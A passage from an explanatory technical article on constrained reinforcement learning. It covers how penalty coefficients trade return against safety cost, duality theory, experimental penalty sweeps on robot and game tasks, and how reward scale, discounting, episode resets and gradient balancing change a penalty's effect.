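The robot could also choose at random between fast and still at the start of each episode. If it chooses fast 40 per cent of the time, its expected return is 0.4 × 25 = 10 and its expected cost is 0.4 × 50 = 20. This mixture beats careful, which has a return of 9 at the same cost.

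Mixing fast and still in other proportions reaches every point on the straight line between them. Mixtures fill in every dent in a frontier. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, a 2020 paper on planning, states that once random policies are allowed, the Pareto frontier and the convex hull are the same. Roijers and colleagues add that the policies in a mixture should be neighbours on the hull. With careful's original return of 15, fast and still are not neighbours, because careful lies between them. Mixing them would return only 10 at a cost of 20, which is worse than careful.

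Whether the mixture is preferable depends on what the designer cares about. Its average cost is 20, but a fast episode has an expected cost of 50, while the careful policy has an expected cost of 20 in every episode. Roijers and colleagues point out that tossing a coin to decide a patient's treatment may be unethical, and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a 2020 blog post, raises problems of accountability and explanation when an autonomous car behaves at random. Using a fixed schedule, with two fast episodes in every five, would avoid the random choice but still concentrate the accidents in the fast episodes.

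A designer who rejects mixtures can instead combine return and cost with the Tchebycheff function. In its simplest form, it scores each policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. If the ideal is the highest return and the lowest cost in the example, 25 and 0, and both shortfalls have equal weight, the largest shortfall is 50 for fast, 25 for still and 20 for careful. Careful therefore wins, even with a return of 9. However, standard reinforcement learning algorithms cannot simply train on this score, because they rely on a sum of rewards over time steps and the score is not such a sum.

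### Straight and curved stretches of frontier

Every point on a straight stretch of frontier has the same slope, so all of them have the same penalised total at one λ, and any other λ selects one end or the other. With fast, still and their mixtures, the cost is 50 at λ = 0.49 and 0 at λ = 0.51. At λ = 0.49, the penalised total of fast is only 0.5 higher than that of still. A small error in training could easily outweigh that difference, so repeated runs with the same λ might finish at opposite ends of the line.

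A nearly straight frontier causes almost the same difficulty. Consider two invented frontiers that both run from a return of 0 at no cost to a return of 25 at a cost of 50:

- nearly straight: J_R = 0.525J_C − 0.0005J_C²
- strongly curved: J_R = J_C − 0.01J_C²

Differentiating each formula gives the slope, and therefore the λ that selects each cost.

| Desired cost | λ on the nearly straight frontier | λ on the strongly curved frontier |
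|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.485 | 0.2 |
| 25 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.515 | 0.8 |

On the nearly straight frontier, all the useful coefficients lie between 0.475 and 0.525. A designer who tried 0.4 and 0.6 would see only the two extremes and might conclude that no compromise existed. On the strongly curved frontier, the same two coefficients would give costs of 30 and 20.

The second derivative measures this sensitivity. If the frontier's slope changes by κ for each unit of cost, then changing λ by Δ moves the cost by about Δ/κ. A change of 0.01 in λ therefore moves the cost by 10 steps on the nearly straight frontier, where κ is 0.001, and by half a step on the curved one, where κ is 0.02.

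The earlier clearance model produces a curved frontier because the expected cost at the best clearance is kσ/λ. Changing the penalty can therefore adjust a robot's margin around a hazard quite finely, but it can also switch the robot abruptly between two strategies, such as driving and standing still. Spoor and colleagues found both steep and flat stretches in measured frontiers.

### The zero duality gap

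A designer with a cost limit needs to know whether some λ corresponds to it. The theory approaches this question through an upper bound on return. For any λ of zero or more, calculate

D(λ) = the largest value of J_R − λ(J_C − d) over all policies

A policy that meets the limit has J_C no greater than d, so the term after the minus sign is zero or negative, and subtracting it cannot lower the score. D(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the best return within the limit. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes this bound. The duality gap is the difference between the minimum bound and the best return within the limit.

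If the careful policy has a return of 9, the cost limit is 25 and the robot can't mix policies, the best permitted return is 9. The lowest bound is 12.5, at λ = 0.5, so the gap is 3.5. If the robot can mix policies, the gap disappears, because driving fast in half of its episodes gives a return of 12.5 and a cost of exactly 25.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the duality gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning in general, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and some policy has a cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). The theorem applies to discounted totals and to policies that can choose actions at random.

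The result is not obvious, because return and cost are complicated functions of the policy. To prove it, Paternain and colleagues describe each policy by the discounted share of time it spends in each combination of state and action. Return and cost are weighted sums of these shares. For any two policies, there is a third whose shares are the average of theirs, so its return and cost are also the averages of theirs. The best return is therefore a concave function of the cost limit, meaning that its graph never bends upward. A standard theorem then implies that the gap is zero.

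This third policy differs from tossing a coin between the two policies at every step. A robot that tossed a coin at each step to decide whether to drive on or stop might take about twice as long to cross a hazard, and so incur cost for twice as many steps inside it. Beutler and Ross warn against assuming that such a coin averages the two policies' returns and costs in proportion to its bias. But they show that a suitably biased coin can meet the limit exactly with the best possible return, if both policies choose the best action in every state for the same λ. They later strengthened this result by showing that, under assumptions that include a finite number of states, the agent needs to randomise between two actions in at most one state.

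With a cost limit of 25, a robot that can stand still outside the hazards easily satisfies Slater's condition. With a limit of 0, no policy can satisfy it, because cost is never negative. Beutler and Ross note that when the limit equals the lowest attainable cost, there may be no finite multiplier that works. In the clearance model, for example, cost is kσ/λ, which shrinks as the penalty grows but never reaches zero.

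Neural networks add an approximation error. Paternain and colleagues show that the gap stays small if the network can closely approximate any policy, including ones that choose actions at random. If it can match the action probabilities to within ε, the shares of time differ by at most ε / (1 − γ), which is 100ε when γ = 0.99. But in continuous control, PPO usually draws actions from a bell curve centered on one action. Such a policy cannot closely imitate one that chooses between two very different actions with equal probability, however large the network is.

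The theorem also assumes that the environment follows one fixed set of probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, a 2025 paper, instead judges an agent by its worst-case return and worst-case cost over a range of possible probabilities. It gives an example with a positive gap, which vanishes when the range narrows to a single value.

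### Why the right coefficient may give the wrong policy

A zero gap means that the right λ gives the correct value for the best permitted return, but training with that λ may still produce a policy that violates the limit.

In the example where careful has a return of 15, with the limit still at 25, the best permitted mixture uses careful in five episodes out of six and fast in the sixth. Its return is 16.7 and its cost is exactly 25. At the matching coefficient, λ = 0.33, careful, fast and every mixture of the two have the same penalised total of 8.3.

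The right mixture scores no higher on r − 0.33c than careful or fast does alone, so an agent trained on this reward could learn careful, which meets the limit but gives up 1.7 of return, or fast, which has twice the permitted cost. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains that a single reward always has an optimal policy without randomness, so an algorithm may well return one of these two. The post compares the problem with rock-paper-scissors. If one player chooses each move with equal probability, the opponent's expected winnings are zero whatever they play. The opponent still has to play the same way, since any other strategy would lose once the first player adapted to it.

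Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which one can infer almost nothing about the policy from the coefficient. An agent monitors two regions and moves between them through a central place. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible in the centre. From the centre it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the centre. If the agent chooses each move by tossing a fair coin, it spends a third of its time in each place, which solves the problem.

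To turn this into a single reward, the designer gives the agent 1 for each step in the centre and λ₁ or λ₂ for each step in a region. If both coefficients are below 1, the agent spends half of its time in the centre, which leaves too little time for the regions. If one coefficient is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region permanently. The correct multipliers both equal 1, but then every step earns the same reward, so all policies are optimal and the reward can't be used to pick out the right one.

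Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that every policy that solves the constrained problem also maximises the penalised total at the right multipliers. When several policies tie for that maximum, some of them may not solve the constrained problem. Their method keeps changing the multipliers while the agent operates, so the agent switches between policies and meets the requirements on average.

If only one policy maximises the penalised total at the right λ, that policy must be the solution. Where the frontier curves, several policies may tie at a given λ, but they all have the same return and cost, so any of them will meet the limit. A small error in λ then causes only a small error in cost, which a designer can correct by adjusting λ and training again.

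## What do experiments find when they vary the penalty?

Researchers also trace a frontier with a sweep, in which they train separate agents with different values of the penalty coefficient λ and record each agent's return and cost. In theory, neither should rise as λ increases. The theory does not determine how fast they fall, or how much the results will differ between two agents trained with the same λ.

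### Two early tests

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) compared a new constrained algorithm with fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50. In one task, called Ant-Circle, a four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but must stay inside a region narrower than that circle. The region has no walls, so only the cost incurred outside it marks the boundary.

With a penalty of 1, the agents maximised their reward but incurred very large safety costs. With a penalty of 5, they kept the cost low but never learned to earn any reward. The experiment tested no penalty between 1 and 5, so it could not have found a good compromise at 2 or 3. Achiam and colleagues report ten runs per algorithm for their main comparison on this robot but do not give the number of runs with the fixed-penalty results.

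The usual cost is 1 for each step in an unsafe state. Achiam and colleagues added the predicted probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state, and applied the penalty to the total. The robot therefore began to lose reward before it crossed the boundary.

In *OptLayer*, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) varied the collision penalty for a simulated arm with two joints. The arm had to bring its tip to a random target without hitting a ball. Its reward at each step was minus the tip's distance from the target, plus 2 if the tip was within 3 cm. A collision ended the episode, which otherwise lasted 200 steps. Pham and colleagues trained three agents with each penalty for 15,000 episodes.

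The agent receives a bonus of 2 for each step near the target, so with a penalty of 20, it needs 10 of these steps to offset one collision, ignoring the small loss for distance.

| Collision penalty | Steps near the target that offset it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | Never learned to avoid the ball |
| 100 | 50 | Reward similar to that with 200, but twice as many collisions |
| 200 | 100 | Half as many collisions as with 100 |
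| 1,000 | 500 | Fewer collisions, but stayed near the starting position |

With a penalty of 20, the best strategy was to go quickly to the target, even at the risk of hitting the ball, which started a new episode. With a penalty of 1,000, one collision outweighed the reward from a full episode beside the target, so the arm did best by staying near its starting position and ignoring targets farther away.

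Raising the penalty from 100 to 200 halved the collisions with little effect on reward, which is the most useful result here. However, Pham and colleagues counted every collision during training, so an agent that learned to avoid the ball sooner would have a lower count even if its final policy was no safer.

### Twenty-five penalties on eight tasks

Testing two or three widely spaced penalty coefficients can locate the extremes but shows little of what happens between them. Spoor and colleagues used 25 coefficients from 0.1 to 10, each about 21 per cent larger than the one before. For each coefficient, they trained ten agents on each of eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, for 35 million steps per agent, and averaged return and cost over the last 5 per cent of training.

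Four of the tasks (Circle, Goal, Button and Push) used the Point robot at level 1. In the other four, simulated bodies with legs (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant) ran forward as fast as they could under a speed limit. Each run took about 23 core-hours, so the 250 runs used to map the frontier for a single task would take a 16-core computer about 15 days.

The λ in this sweep sets how much of each training update goes towards reducing cost. The algorithm first scales the cost gradient to the same size as the return gradient, then gives it a weight of λ / (1 + λ). Cost therefore gets 9 per cent of the weight at λ = 0.1, 50 per cent at λ = 1 and 91 per cent at λ = 10.

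The frontiers had different shapes:

- In Circle, the frontier was steep up to a cost of about 20 and much flatter beyond that.
- In Button, the slope was similar along the whole frontier.
- In Hopper, the frontier was steep below a cost of about 25, flatter from 25 to 300, and steep again above 300.

The plot for Circle extends to costs of around 200, so a designer could remove most of the cost with little loss of return, and would lose a lot of return only when removing the last 20 or so unsafe steps. In Button, avoiding each unsafe step reduced the return by about the same amount, whether the agent was reckless or careful to begin with. Button's frontier is therefore nearly straight, so a small change in λ can change the cost a lot.

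The second steep stretch in the Hopper curve probably comes from the training or the averaging, because a theorem by Paternain and colleagues implies that the true frontier should never get steeper as cost rises if policies can choose actions at random. Some runs may have stopped short of the best policy for their λ, and the plotted curve is a smoothed average of ten runs.

In six of the eight tasks, return and cost both fell steadily as the penalty coefficient λ rose. In Push and Hopper, return rose slightly over small ranges of λ. Spoor and colleagues suggest that smoothing across high-variance runs may have caused this. Slightly too little training could also have caused it, since neighbouring values of λ were so close together.

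### A steep drop in PointGoal1

For each task and cost limit, Spoor and colleagues then found the λ at which the smoothed cost curve crossed the limit and trained ten agents with λ fixed at that value. The table gives average results for the four navigation tasks, with the standard deviation between runs after each average.

| Task | Cost limit | λ | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 25 | 0.80 | 45.2 ± 1.1 | 4.8 ± 3.9 |
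| Circle | 10 | 1.07 | 43.4 ± 3.4 | 3.9 ± 2.6 |
| Goal | 25 | 2.31 | 23.8 ± 0.9 | 25.5 ± 1.8 |
| Goal | 10 | 4.67 | 5.8 ± 2.8 | 8.5 ± 4.8 |
| Button | 25 | 4.33 | 3.8 ± 1.1 | 14.1 ± 4.9 |
| Button | 10 | 7.95 | 0.3 ± 0.6 | 11.4 ± 2.1 |
| Push | 25 | 0.73 | 5.0 ± 3.5 | 28.1 ± 5.9 |
| Push | 10 | 2.24 | 0.9 ± 0.6 | 11.9 ± 2.4 |

In Goal, roughly doubling λ cut the cost from 25.5 to 8.5 and the return from 23.8 to 5.8. The agents gave up three quarters of their return to avoid two thirds of their unsafe steps. The average slope of the frontier between these two points is

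(23.8 − 5.8) / (25.5 − 8.5) ≈ 1.06

so each unsafe step avoided lost about one unit of return. The spread between runs puts an uncertainty of roughly 0.2 on this figure.

An agent with a return of 23.8 over 1,000 steps earns about 0.024 per step, so each unsafe step avoided reduced the return by as much as the agent normally earned in about 45 steps. In the earlier detour example, avoiding an unsafe step took little more than one extra step, so longer detours alone are unlikely to account for the drop in return. The agents with λ = 4.67 had probably stopped pursuing the goal for much of the time.

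The agents trained with λ = 4.67 may not have reached the highest return possible at their level of cost. A robot that used the λ = 2.31 policy in one episode out of three and otherwise stood still outside the hazards would have the same average cost, 8.5, but a return of 7.9 instead of 5.8. The runs with λ = 4.67 varied too much for this difference to be certain, but it suggests that the larger penalty made the task harder to learn as well as favoring a more cautious policy.

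The frontier is much flatter at higher costs. Agents trained with an adaptive penalty reached a return of 24.7 at a cost of 30.8, so the last 5 unsafe steps added less than one unit of return. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing algorithms on this task with cost limits of 15 and 40, because the frontier is steep at 15 and flatter at 40.

The runs also became less consistent. The standard deviation of the return was about 4 per cent of the average with λ = 2.31 and almost half the average with λ = 4.67.

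### How well a sweep predicts the next agent

Choosing λ from a completed sweep gave close to the intended cost in Goal but not in Circle. In Goal, the cost was 25.5 for a limit of 25 and 8.5 for a limit of 10. In Circle, the coefficient chosen for a limit of 25 gave a cost of only 4.8.

Spoor and colleagues chose 16 coefficients in this way across all eight tasks, with limits of 10 and 25 for navigation and 25 and 400 for the speed tasks. Only seven gave an average cost within 20 per cent of the limit, while eight gave a cost below that range and one gave a cost above it. Seven of the 16 averages were above the limit, some only slightly.

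Spoor and colleagues attribute deviations from the plotted frontiers to smoothing. If cost drops sharply within a small range of λ, smoothing turns the drop into a gentle slope, which may cross the limit at a λ just beyond the real drop.

The results for the Circle agents give some support to this explanation. The plotted frontier is steep up to a cost of about 20, but the agents still had a return of 43.4 at a cost of 3.9. Much of the real fall in return seems to happen at costs below 4, and smoothing could have spread it over a wider range.

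The average cost can also conceal large differences between runs. For the HalfCheetah speed task with a limit of 400, the agents with λ = 0.79 had an average cost of 284 and a standard deviation of 428. Costs in this task range from 0 to about 1,000. If three of the ten agents had finished near 950 and the other seven near 0, the average and standard deviation would be almost the same. In that case, no agent would have a cost near the average, and a designer who trained only one would get either a very safe policy or a very unsafe one.

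The return can vary just as much when the cost is low. In the Ant speed task, the coefficient chosen for a limit of 25 reduced the average cost to 0.5, but the average return was −2,602, with a standard deviation of 6,697.

### The same penalty on harder tasks

In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) provide evidence on whether a penalty tuned on an easy version of a task can be kept for harder ones. They used six tasks in the engine of the video game Doom, each with three levels of difficulty. The agent sees through a first-person camera. One of the methods they tested, PPOCost, trains PPO with the cost counted as negative reward. They ran each method five times for 500 million steps and examined the effect of scaling the cost in a separate test.

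In Collateral Damage, the agent stands still and fires rockets at distant targets while trying not to kill bystanders. At higher levels the targets move faster, everyone is farther away and there are more bystanders.

| Level | Return, cost ignored | Return, cost penalised | Cost, cost ignored | Cost, cost penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.6 | 68.7 | 41.1 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 53.6 | 21.9 | 61.1 | 8.2 |
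| 3 | 34.9 | 3.9 | 84.4 | 1.4 |

At level 1, the easy version, agents with a fixed penalty kept most of their return but still killed many bystanders. At level 3, the hardest, they caused little harm but achieved very little. A method that adjusted its penalty to meet the task's cost budget finished with a cost of about 5 at all three levels. The fixed penalty was therefore too weak for that budget at level 1 and stronger than necessary at level 3.

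Remedy Rush is closer to the navigation tasks. The agent walks around collecting health items and avoiding harmful ones, and each harmful item has a cost of 1. At level 1, the penalty reduced the cost from 52.4 to 6.8 and the return from 50.8 to 28.2. At levels 2 and 3, the penalised agents collected almost nothing, with a return of 0.01 and a cost of 0.03 or less.

Harmful items outnumber small health vials 4 to 3 at level 1, 3 to 1 at level 2 and 8 to 1 at level 3. The lights also sometimes go out at levels 2 and 3. An agent that moves at random early in training would therefore collect mostly penalties, and it may learn to avoid all items before it can tell them apart.

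In Detonator's Dilemma, where the agent shoots explosive barrels with bystanders nearby, the cost under the fixed penalty rose instead, from 8.5 at level 1 to 15.6 at level 2 and 19.8 at level 3. The method with the adjustable penalty again finished near 5. Someone who had tuned the fixed penalty at level 1 would not have known whether to raise or lower it for level 3. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that PPOCost cannot guarantee that the cost stays within the budget.

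*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) also found that the best penalty depends on the task. A safeguard replaces any unsafe action with a safe one, and the penalty discourages the agent from proposing unsafe actions. In a pendulum task, every penalty factor tested made the safeguard intervene less often. A simulated quadrotor needed one of the higher factors. In a navigation task with an obstacle always between the start and the goal, a low factor worked best. The paper attributes this to a conflict between safety and performance, since the best actions for reaching the goal were usually unsafe.

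Increasing the penalty may also have little effect over a wide range, as in Hao's arm experiment. In a preliminary test, a penalty of 1 gave a clearance of 5.5 mm, less than with the default penalty of 0.2. The test had only two runs, so the drop may be due to chance.

### A penalty applied after training

In all the sweeps so far, the agent learned with the penalty in place. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) applied the penalty only after training. An in-context agent's neural network stays fixed, but its input includes a record of the agent's earlier episodes, so the agent can adapt to a new layout without further training.

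The network assigns a probability to each possible action and also predicts the action's immediate cost, ĉ. At deployment, the method multiplies the probability by

exp(−λĉ)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The unit of ĉ is the standard deviation of the cost per step in the training data. Suppose that two actions start out equally likely, but one has a predicted cost one unit higher. With λ = 0.3, that action becomes 74 per cent as likely as the other. With λ = 1 the figure is 37 per cent, and with λ = 10 it is less than 0.01 per cent.

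Kwon and colleagues tested eight fixed penalties from 0.3 to 1,000 in five environments, with three trained models for each. In DarkRoom, the agent searches a grid for a hidden goal among hidden obstacles. PointGoal and CarGoal use the usual robots but without a working distance scanner, so a robot discovers a goal or hazard only by reaching it. The robot gets 20 episodes in the same layout and earns a return of 1 whenever it reaches the goal. The last two environments have a hidden speed limit.

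They used two rules to choose coefficients from the sweep. The first was to take the largest λ up to which the average return stayed above 75 per cent of its value without a penalty. The second was to exclude coefficients above that maximum and those whose return was clearly lower than with no penalty, allowing for statistical error, then take the remaining coefficient with the fewest episodes over budget.

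| Environment | Largest λ that kept 75% of the return | Safest λ with no clear loss of return |
|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 1 | 0.3 |
| PointGoal | 30 | 1 |
| CarGoal | 10 | None |
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 0.3 |
| Ant | 30 | 10 |

In CarGoal, even the smallest coefficient, 0.3, measurably reduced the return, though the loss may have been small. Kwon and colleagues still used 0.3, because its return came closest to the return without a penalty, and tested it on new layouts. The robot reached the goal in 48.4 per cent of its final episodes, compared with 50.6 per cent without a penalty. Its average cost fell from 14.3 to 13.3, and the share of episodes over budget fell from 20.1 to 18.7 per cent.

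Raising the penalty coefficient λ reduced the return in all five environments. It also reduced the share of episodes over budget in DarkRoom and the two speed tasks, but in PointGoal and CarGoal this share sometimes rose. Kwon and colleagues prove that raising λ cannot increase the expected predicted cost of the next action if the agent's history stays the same. The proof does not cover the cost of a whole episode, because a different action takes the agent somewhere else and changes its history.

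The network predicts only the next step's cost. A robot could avoid a small cost now and end up among more hazards a few steps later. It may also take longer to reach the goal, which gives it more time to run into hazards.

An agent trained with a larger λ can learn a different route because it experiences the long-term results of its actions. Here, λ is applied at deployment and only changes how often the agent picks each action to which its network already gives a reasonable probability. A weak effect at deployment therefore does not show that the penalty would be weak during training.

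### Where the sweeps agree and where they cannot be compared

Large penalties usually reduced both cost and return, and the exceptions mostly involved small differences between neighbouring coefficients or very noisy results. Several sweeps ended with agents that avoided harm by hardly attempting the task. This happened with a running robot, a robot arm and a first-person game, and under different learning algorithms, so it is unlikely to be specific to one simulator.

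They agree less about how much a given increase matters. In Ant-Circle, a fivefold increase took the agents from very large costs to no reward at all. In PointGoal1, a twofold increase removed three quarters of the return. On Hao's arm, a 25-fold increase made almost no difference. Comparing ratios removes the units of reward and cost, but the coefficients still did different things:

| Sweep | Coefficients | What the coefficient multiplied |
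|---|---|---|
| Achiam and colleagues | 1, 5, 50 | Cost plus the predicted risk of entering an unsafe state soon |
| Pham and colleagues | 20, 100, 200, 1,000 | A single collision, which ended the episode |
| Spoor and colleagues | 25 values from 0.1 to 10 | The cost gradient, rescaled to match the return gradient |
| Hao | 0.2, 1, 5, 10 | Each step inside a pillar |
| Kwon and colleagues | 8 values from 0.3 to 1,000 | The predicted cost of the next action, after training |

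A penalty of 10 meant different things in these studies. For Hao's arm, it applied at each step of contact. In the sweep by Spoor and colleagues, it gave cost 91 per cent of the weight in each update, and in the in-context study it almost ruled out some actions. In the study by Pham and colleagues, a collision ended the episode, so the arm also lost any reward it could still have earned, which made the real penalty larger than the stated one.

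The λ that suits a given cost limit also depends partly on the learning algorithm. In a preliminary test, Spoor and colleagues repeated the Circle sweep with SAC in place of PPO, keeping the task and the definition of cost the same. They used 15 coefficients from 0.1 to 10, with five runs for each. The frontier had a different shape, and PPO reached better combinations of return and cost.

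## Why does the same penalty act differently in different tasks?

The penalty coefficient λ is the reward subtracted per unit of cost, so its effect depends on the scales of both reward and cost. A robot with a return of 25 over 1,000 steps earns an average of 0.025 per step. If each step in a hazard has a cost of 1 and λ = 1, one hazard step cancels 40 steps of average earnings. If the designer multiplies the task reward by ten and keeps λ at 1, the robot earns 0.25 per step and the same hazard step cancels only 4 steps of earnings.

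Multiplying the reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best within a given cost limit. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) considers two tasks that are identical except that the second gives ρ times as much reward. The same policy solves both, but the penalty coefficient λ that selects it is ρ times as large in the second task. A coefficient copied from one paper to another therefore needs rescaling to match the new task's reward.

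### What counts as one unit of cost

Some simulators count every step of contact with a hazard, while others count each collision once. The 8-step crossing in the earlier example therefore loses 8λ under the per-step rule and λ under the per-event rule. The per-event rule also gives a robot already inside a hazard no incentive to leave quickly, because staying adds no penalty.

*Aeolus Ocean* (2023), a simulator for unmanned ships, shows how a per-step penalty can add up. A ship loses 0.25 for each step in collision and earns 3 for reaching a waypoint, so 12 steps of contact cancel one waypoint. A ship that hits something and doesn't move away can lose 375, the reward for 125 waypoints. There is a further penalty of 3 at the end of the episode.

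The total penalty also depends on the length of a time step. Halving it turns an 8-step crossing into a 16-step crossing and doubles the penalty, while the progress reward stays the same because it depends on distance. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined ten driving papers in detail and found time steps from 33 milliseconds to 2 seconds. One second of contact would count as about 30 units of cost at the shortest time step and half a unit at the longest.

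Hazard density affects untrained and skilled robots differently. If hazards cover a tenth of the floor, an untrained robot that ignores them spends about 100 of its 1,000 steps inside them, so λ = 0.1 reduces its reward by 10. If they cover a fifth, the same λ reduces it by 20. A skilled robot can go round the hazards, but the detours are longer on a crowded floor, so making them worthwhile takes a larger λ. The same λ can therefore be too large for learning to start and too small for the finished policy to avoid every hazard.

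### Discounting

A discount factor γ below 1 changes how heavily a penalty weighs against a reward when the two come at different times. Suppose a robot earns a reward only on arrival, 100 steps away, and has a hazard directly in front of it. With γ = 0.99, the reward keeps 37 per cent of its value and the penalty keeps almost all of its value, so the penalty weighs about 2.7 times as much against the reward as it would without discounting. With γ = 0.9, which one of the driving papers used, the reward keeps less than 0.01 per cent of its value, so almost any penalty outweighs it.

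A progress reward largely removes this effect, because the robot receives the reward at about the same time as it meets the hazards. That is why discounting hardly changed the detour threshold in the Goal task.

### When a collision ends the episode

In many simulators, though not in Safety Gym's Goal task, a collision ends the episode, so the robot incurs the penalty and also loses its future reward. If it would have earned 0.025 per step and γ = 0.99, the discounted value of that lost reward is 0.025 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.5. A penalty of 1 therefore acts like a penalty of 3.5.

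When a collision ends the episode, a robot can also do better by crashing than by continuing. Some rewards subtract a small amount at every step to encourage speed. If a robot loses 0.05 per step and has little prospect of reaching the goal, continuing is worth −0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = −5 with a discount factor of 0.99. Crashing with a penalty of 1 is worth −1, which is 4 more than continuing.

| Discount factor | Effect of crashing if carrying on earns 0.025 per step | Effect of crashing if carrying on loses 0.05 per step |
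|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Loses 1.25 | Loses 0.5 |
| 0.99 | Loses 3.5 | Gains 4 |
| 1, with 1,000 steps left | Loses 26 | Gains 49 |

*Illustrative figures for a stated penalty of 1.*

This probably explains why the agents without a graded term came to collide every time in Hao's preliminary robot-arm runs, where a collision ended the episode. With the step and collision penalties from the main experiments, 0.05 and 0.2, the collision penalty is offset if crashing saves the arm four further steps, or fewer once the penalty for distance is included. An arm that reliably reaches the goal would lose its success bonus by crashing, but an untrained arm's behavior does not yet reflect that bonus.

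A larger penalty would remove the incentive to crash if it exceeded the discounted loss from carrying on. The designer could also let the episode continue after a collision, as Hao did.

### Continuing after a collision

Ending an episode both cuts off future reward and moves the robot to a new starting position. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, separated these effects. Their simulated robots used a laser scanner to steer towards a goal, earning 10 on arrival, losing 10 for a collision and receiving a reward for progress. In the standard version, every collision reset the scene with a new start and goal. In the new version, the robot stayed where it was and tried again, and the simulator reset the scene only when the robot reached its collision limit.

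The learning algorithm still treated every collision as the end of the episode, so the estimated value of an action that led to a crash included only the −10 penalty and none of the reward the robot earned after trying again. The algorithm also discarded the first collision-free step after each crash so that the robot would not learn to treat a position against a wall as a normal starting point. The penalty therefore had the same weight in both versions, and only the robot's experience differed.

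Wang and colleagues trained ten agents per method for 50,000 steps and tested each on 50 navigation tasks, counting any collision as a failure. Agents with a budget of two collisions reached success rates of 50, 70 and 80 per cent in at least 36.7 per cent fewer steps than agents with immediate resets. Their final success rate was also higher than with immediate resets, at 96 per cent compared with 93 in the training environment and 80 per cent compared with 74 in an unfamiliar one. The gain in speed is more convincing than the gain in final success, because 3 percentage points is only one or two tasks out of 50 and the training was short.

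Agents with a budget of 50 collisions did worse than agents given immediate resets throughout training. Wang and colleagues attribute this to robots that got stuck and filled the training data with near-identical crashes. When they discarded collisions in which the robot had turned less than 3 degrees, the gap between the best and worst budgets in the unfamiliar environment fell from 9.4 to 4.6 percentage points.

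The experiment does not measure what happens when a collision no longer cuts off future reward. If a designer lets episodes continue after a collision and does not mark the collision as an ending for the learning algorithm, the hidden part of the penalty disappears. In the example above, the effective penalty would fall from 3.5 to 1.

### Rescaling inside the code

Two programs can use the same λ, reward and cost and still apply different penalties, because the code may rescale the quantities before it updates the policy. Most of these algorithms work with advantages. The advantage of an action is how much better it turns out than what the policy achieves on average from the same state. The code estimates one advantage for reward, A_r, and another for cost, A_c. In SafePO, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, the documentation page *Lagrangian Methods* gives the combined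 advantage as

A = (A_r − λA_c) / (1 + λ)

Stooke and colleagues use the same division because a large λ would otherwise cause very large policy changes and destabilise learning. Dividing everything by the same number leaves the best policy for a fixed λ unchanged, but it shrinks the part of each update that comes from the task. With λ = 9, the reward advantage is a tenth of its original size, so the agent may learn the task more slowly than one would expect from the penalised reward alone. If the code then standardises the combined advantage, as many versions of PPO do, the division cancels out.

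Other settings do change the exchange rate between reward and cost. SafePO has options to normalise rewards and costs, which usually means dividing them by a running measure of their spread. If a designer normalises only the reward, the same λ offsets a different amount of the original reward as training proceeds. Stooke and colleagues list a cost scaling of 1/10 among their settings. If the update uses this scaled cost, λ = 1 subtracts only 0.1 for each unsafe step.

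### Balancing the gradients

Stooke and colleagues also proposed a way to make λ independent of the units. The gradient of the return is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises return fastest, and its norm, or length, measures how fast. The cost has a gradient of its own. At each update, their method calculates

β = ‖∇J_R‖ / ‖∇J_C‖

and multiplies the cost gradient by β, which makes it as long as the return gradient. The update is then

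(∇J_R − λβ∇J_C) / (1 + λ)

If the designer multiplies the reward by ten, ∇J_R and β both become ten times as large, and the balance between return and cost stays the same.

To test this, Stooke and colleagues trained agents on PointGoal1 with the reward multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, using an algorithm that adjusts λ to meet a cost limit of 25. Without balancing, the three versions learned very differently, and with the largest reward, λ was still rising when training ended and had not reached the value required to meet the limit. With balancing, the three learning curves were nearly identical. An alternative that compared how much each objective changed the policy's action probabilities also worked, but less consistently.

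Spoor and colleagues used the gradient version for all their runs. Without balancing, the update would follow ∇J_R − λ∇J_C, so a coefficient of λ with balancing acts like a coefficient of λβ without it. Suppose the return gradient has length 2 and the cost gradient has length 20. Then β is 0.1, and λ = 1 subtracts 0.1 per unsafe step. If the lengths later become 1 and 0.5, β is 2 and the same λ subtracts 2 per unsafe step, which is twenty times as much.

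The Goal task results allow a rough conversion. Between λ = 2.31 and λ = 4.67, the frontier had an average slope of about 1.06, and on a smooth frontier the slope equals the raw coefficient. If the trained agents were close to the frontier, β was therefore roughly 0.2 to 0.5. A designer who copied 4.67 into an ordinary penalised reward would apply a penalty several times as large as the experiment's.

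Balancing also changes which trade-offs a fixed λ can select. On the frontier, a small policy change that raises return also raises cost, so the two gradients point the same way. Once balancing gives them equal lengths, they cancel only if λ = 1. With exact gradients, an agent would keep moving towards higher return if λ were smaller, or towards lower cost if it were larger. Measured gradients are noisy and imperfectly aligned, which is probably why coefficients such as 2.31 still produced a compromise.

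Balancing removes the units but not the other differences between tasks. For the same cost limit of 25, Spoor and colleagues chose coefficients ranging from 0.73 in Push to 4.33 in Button.

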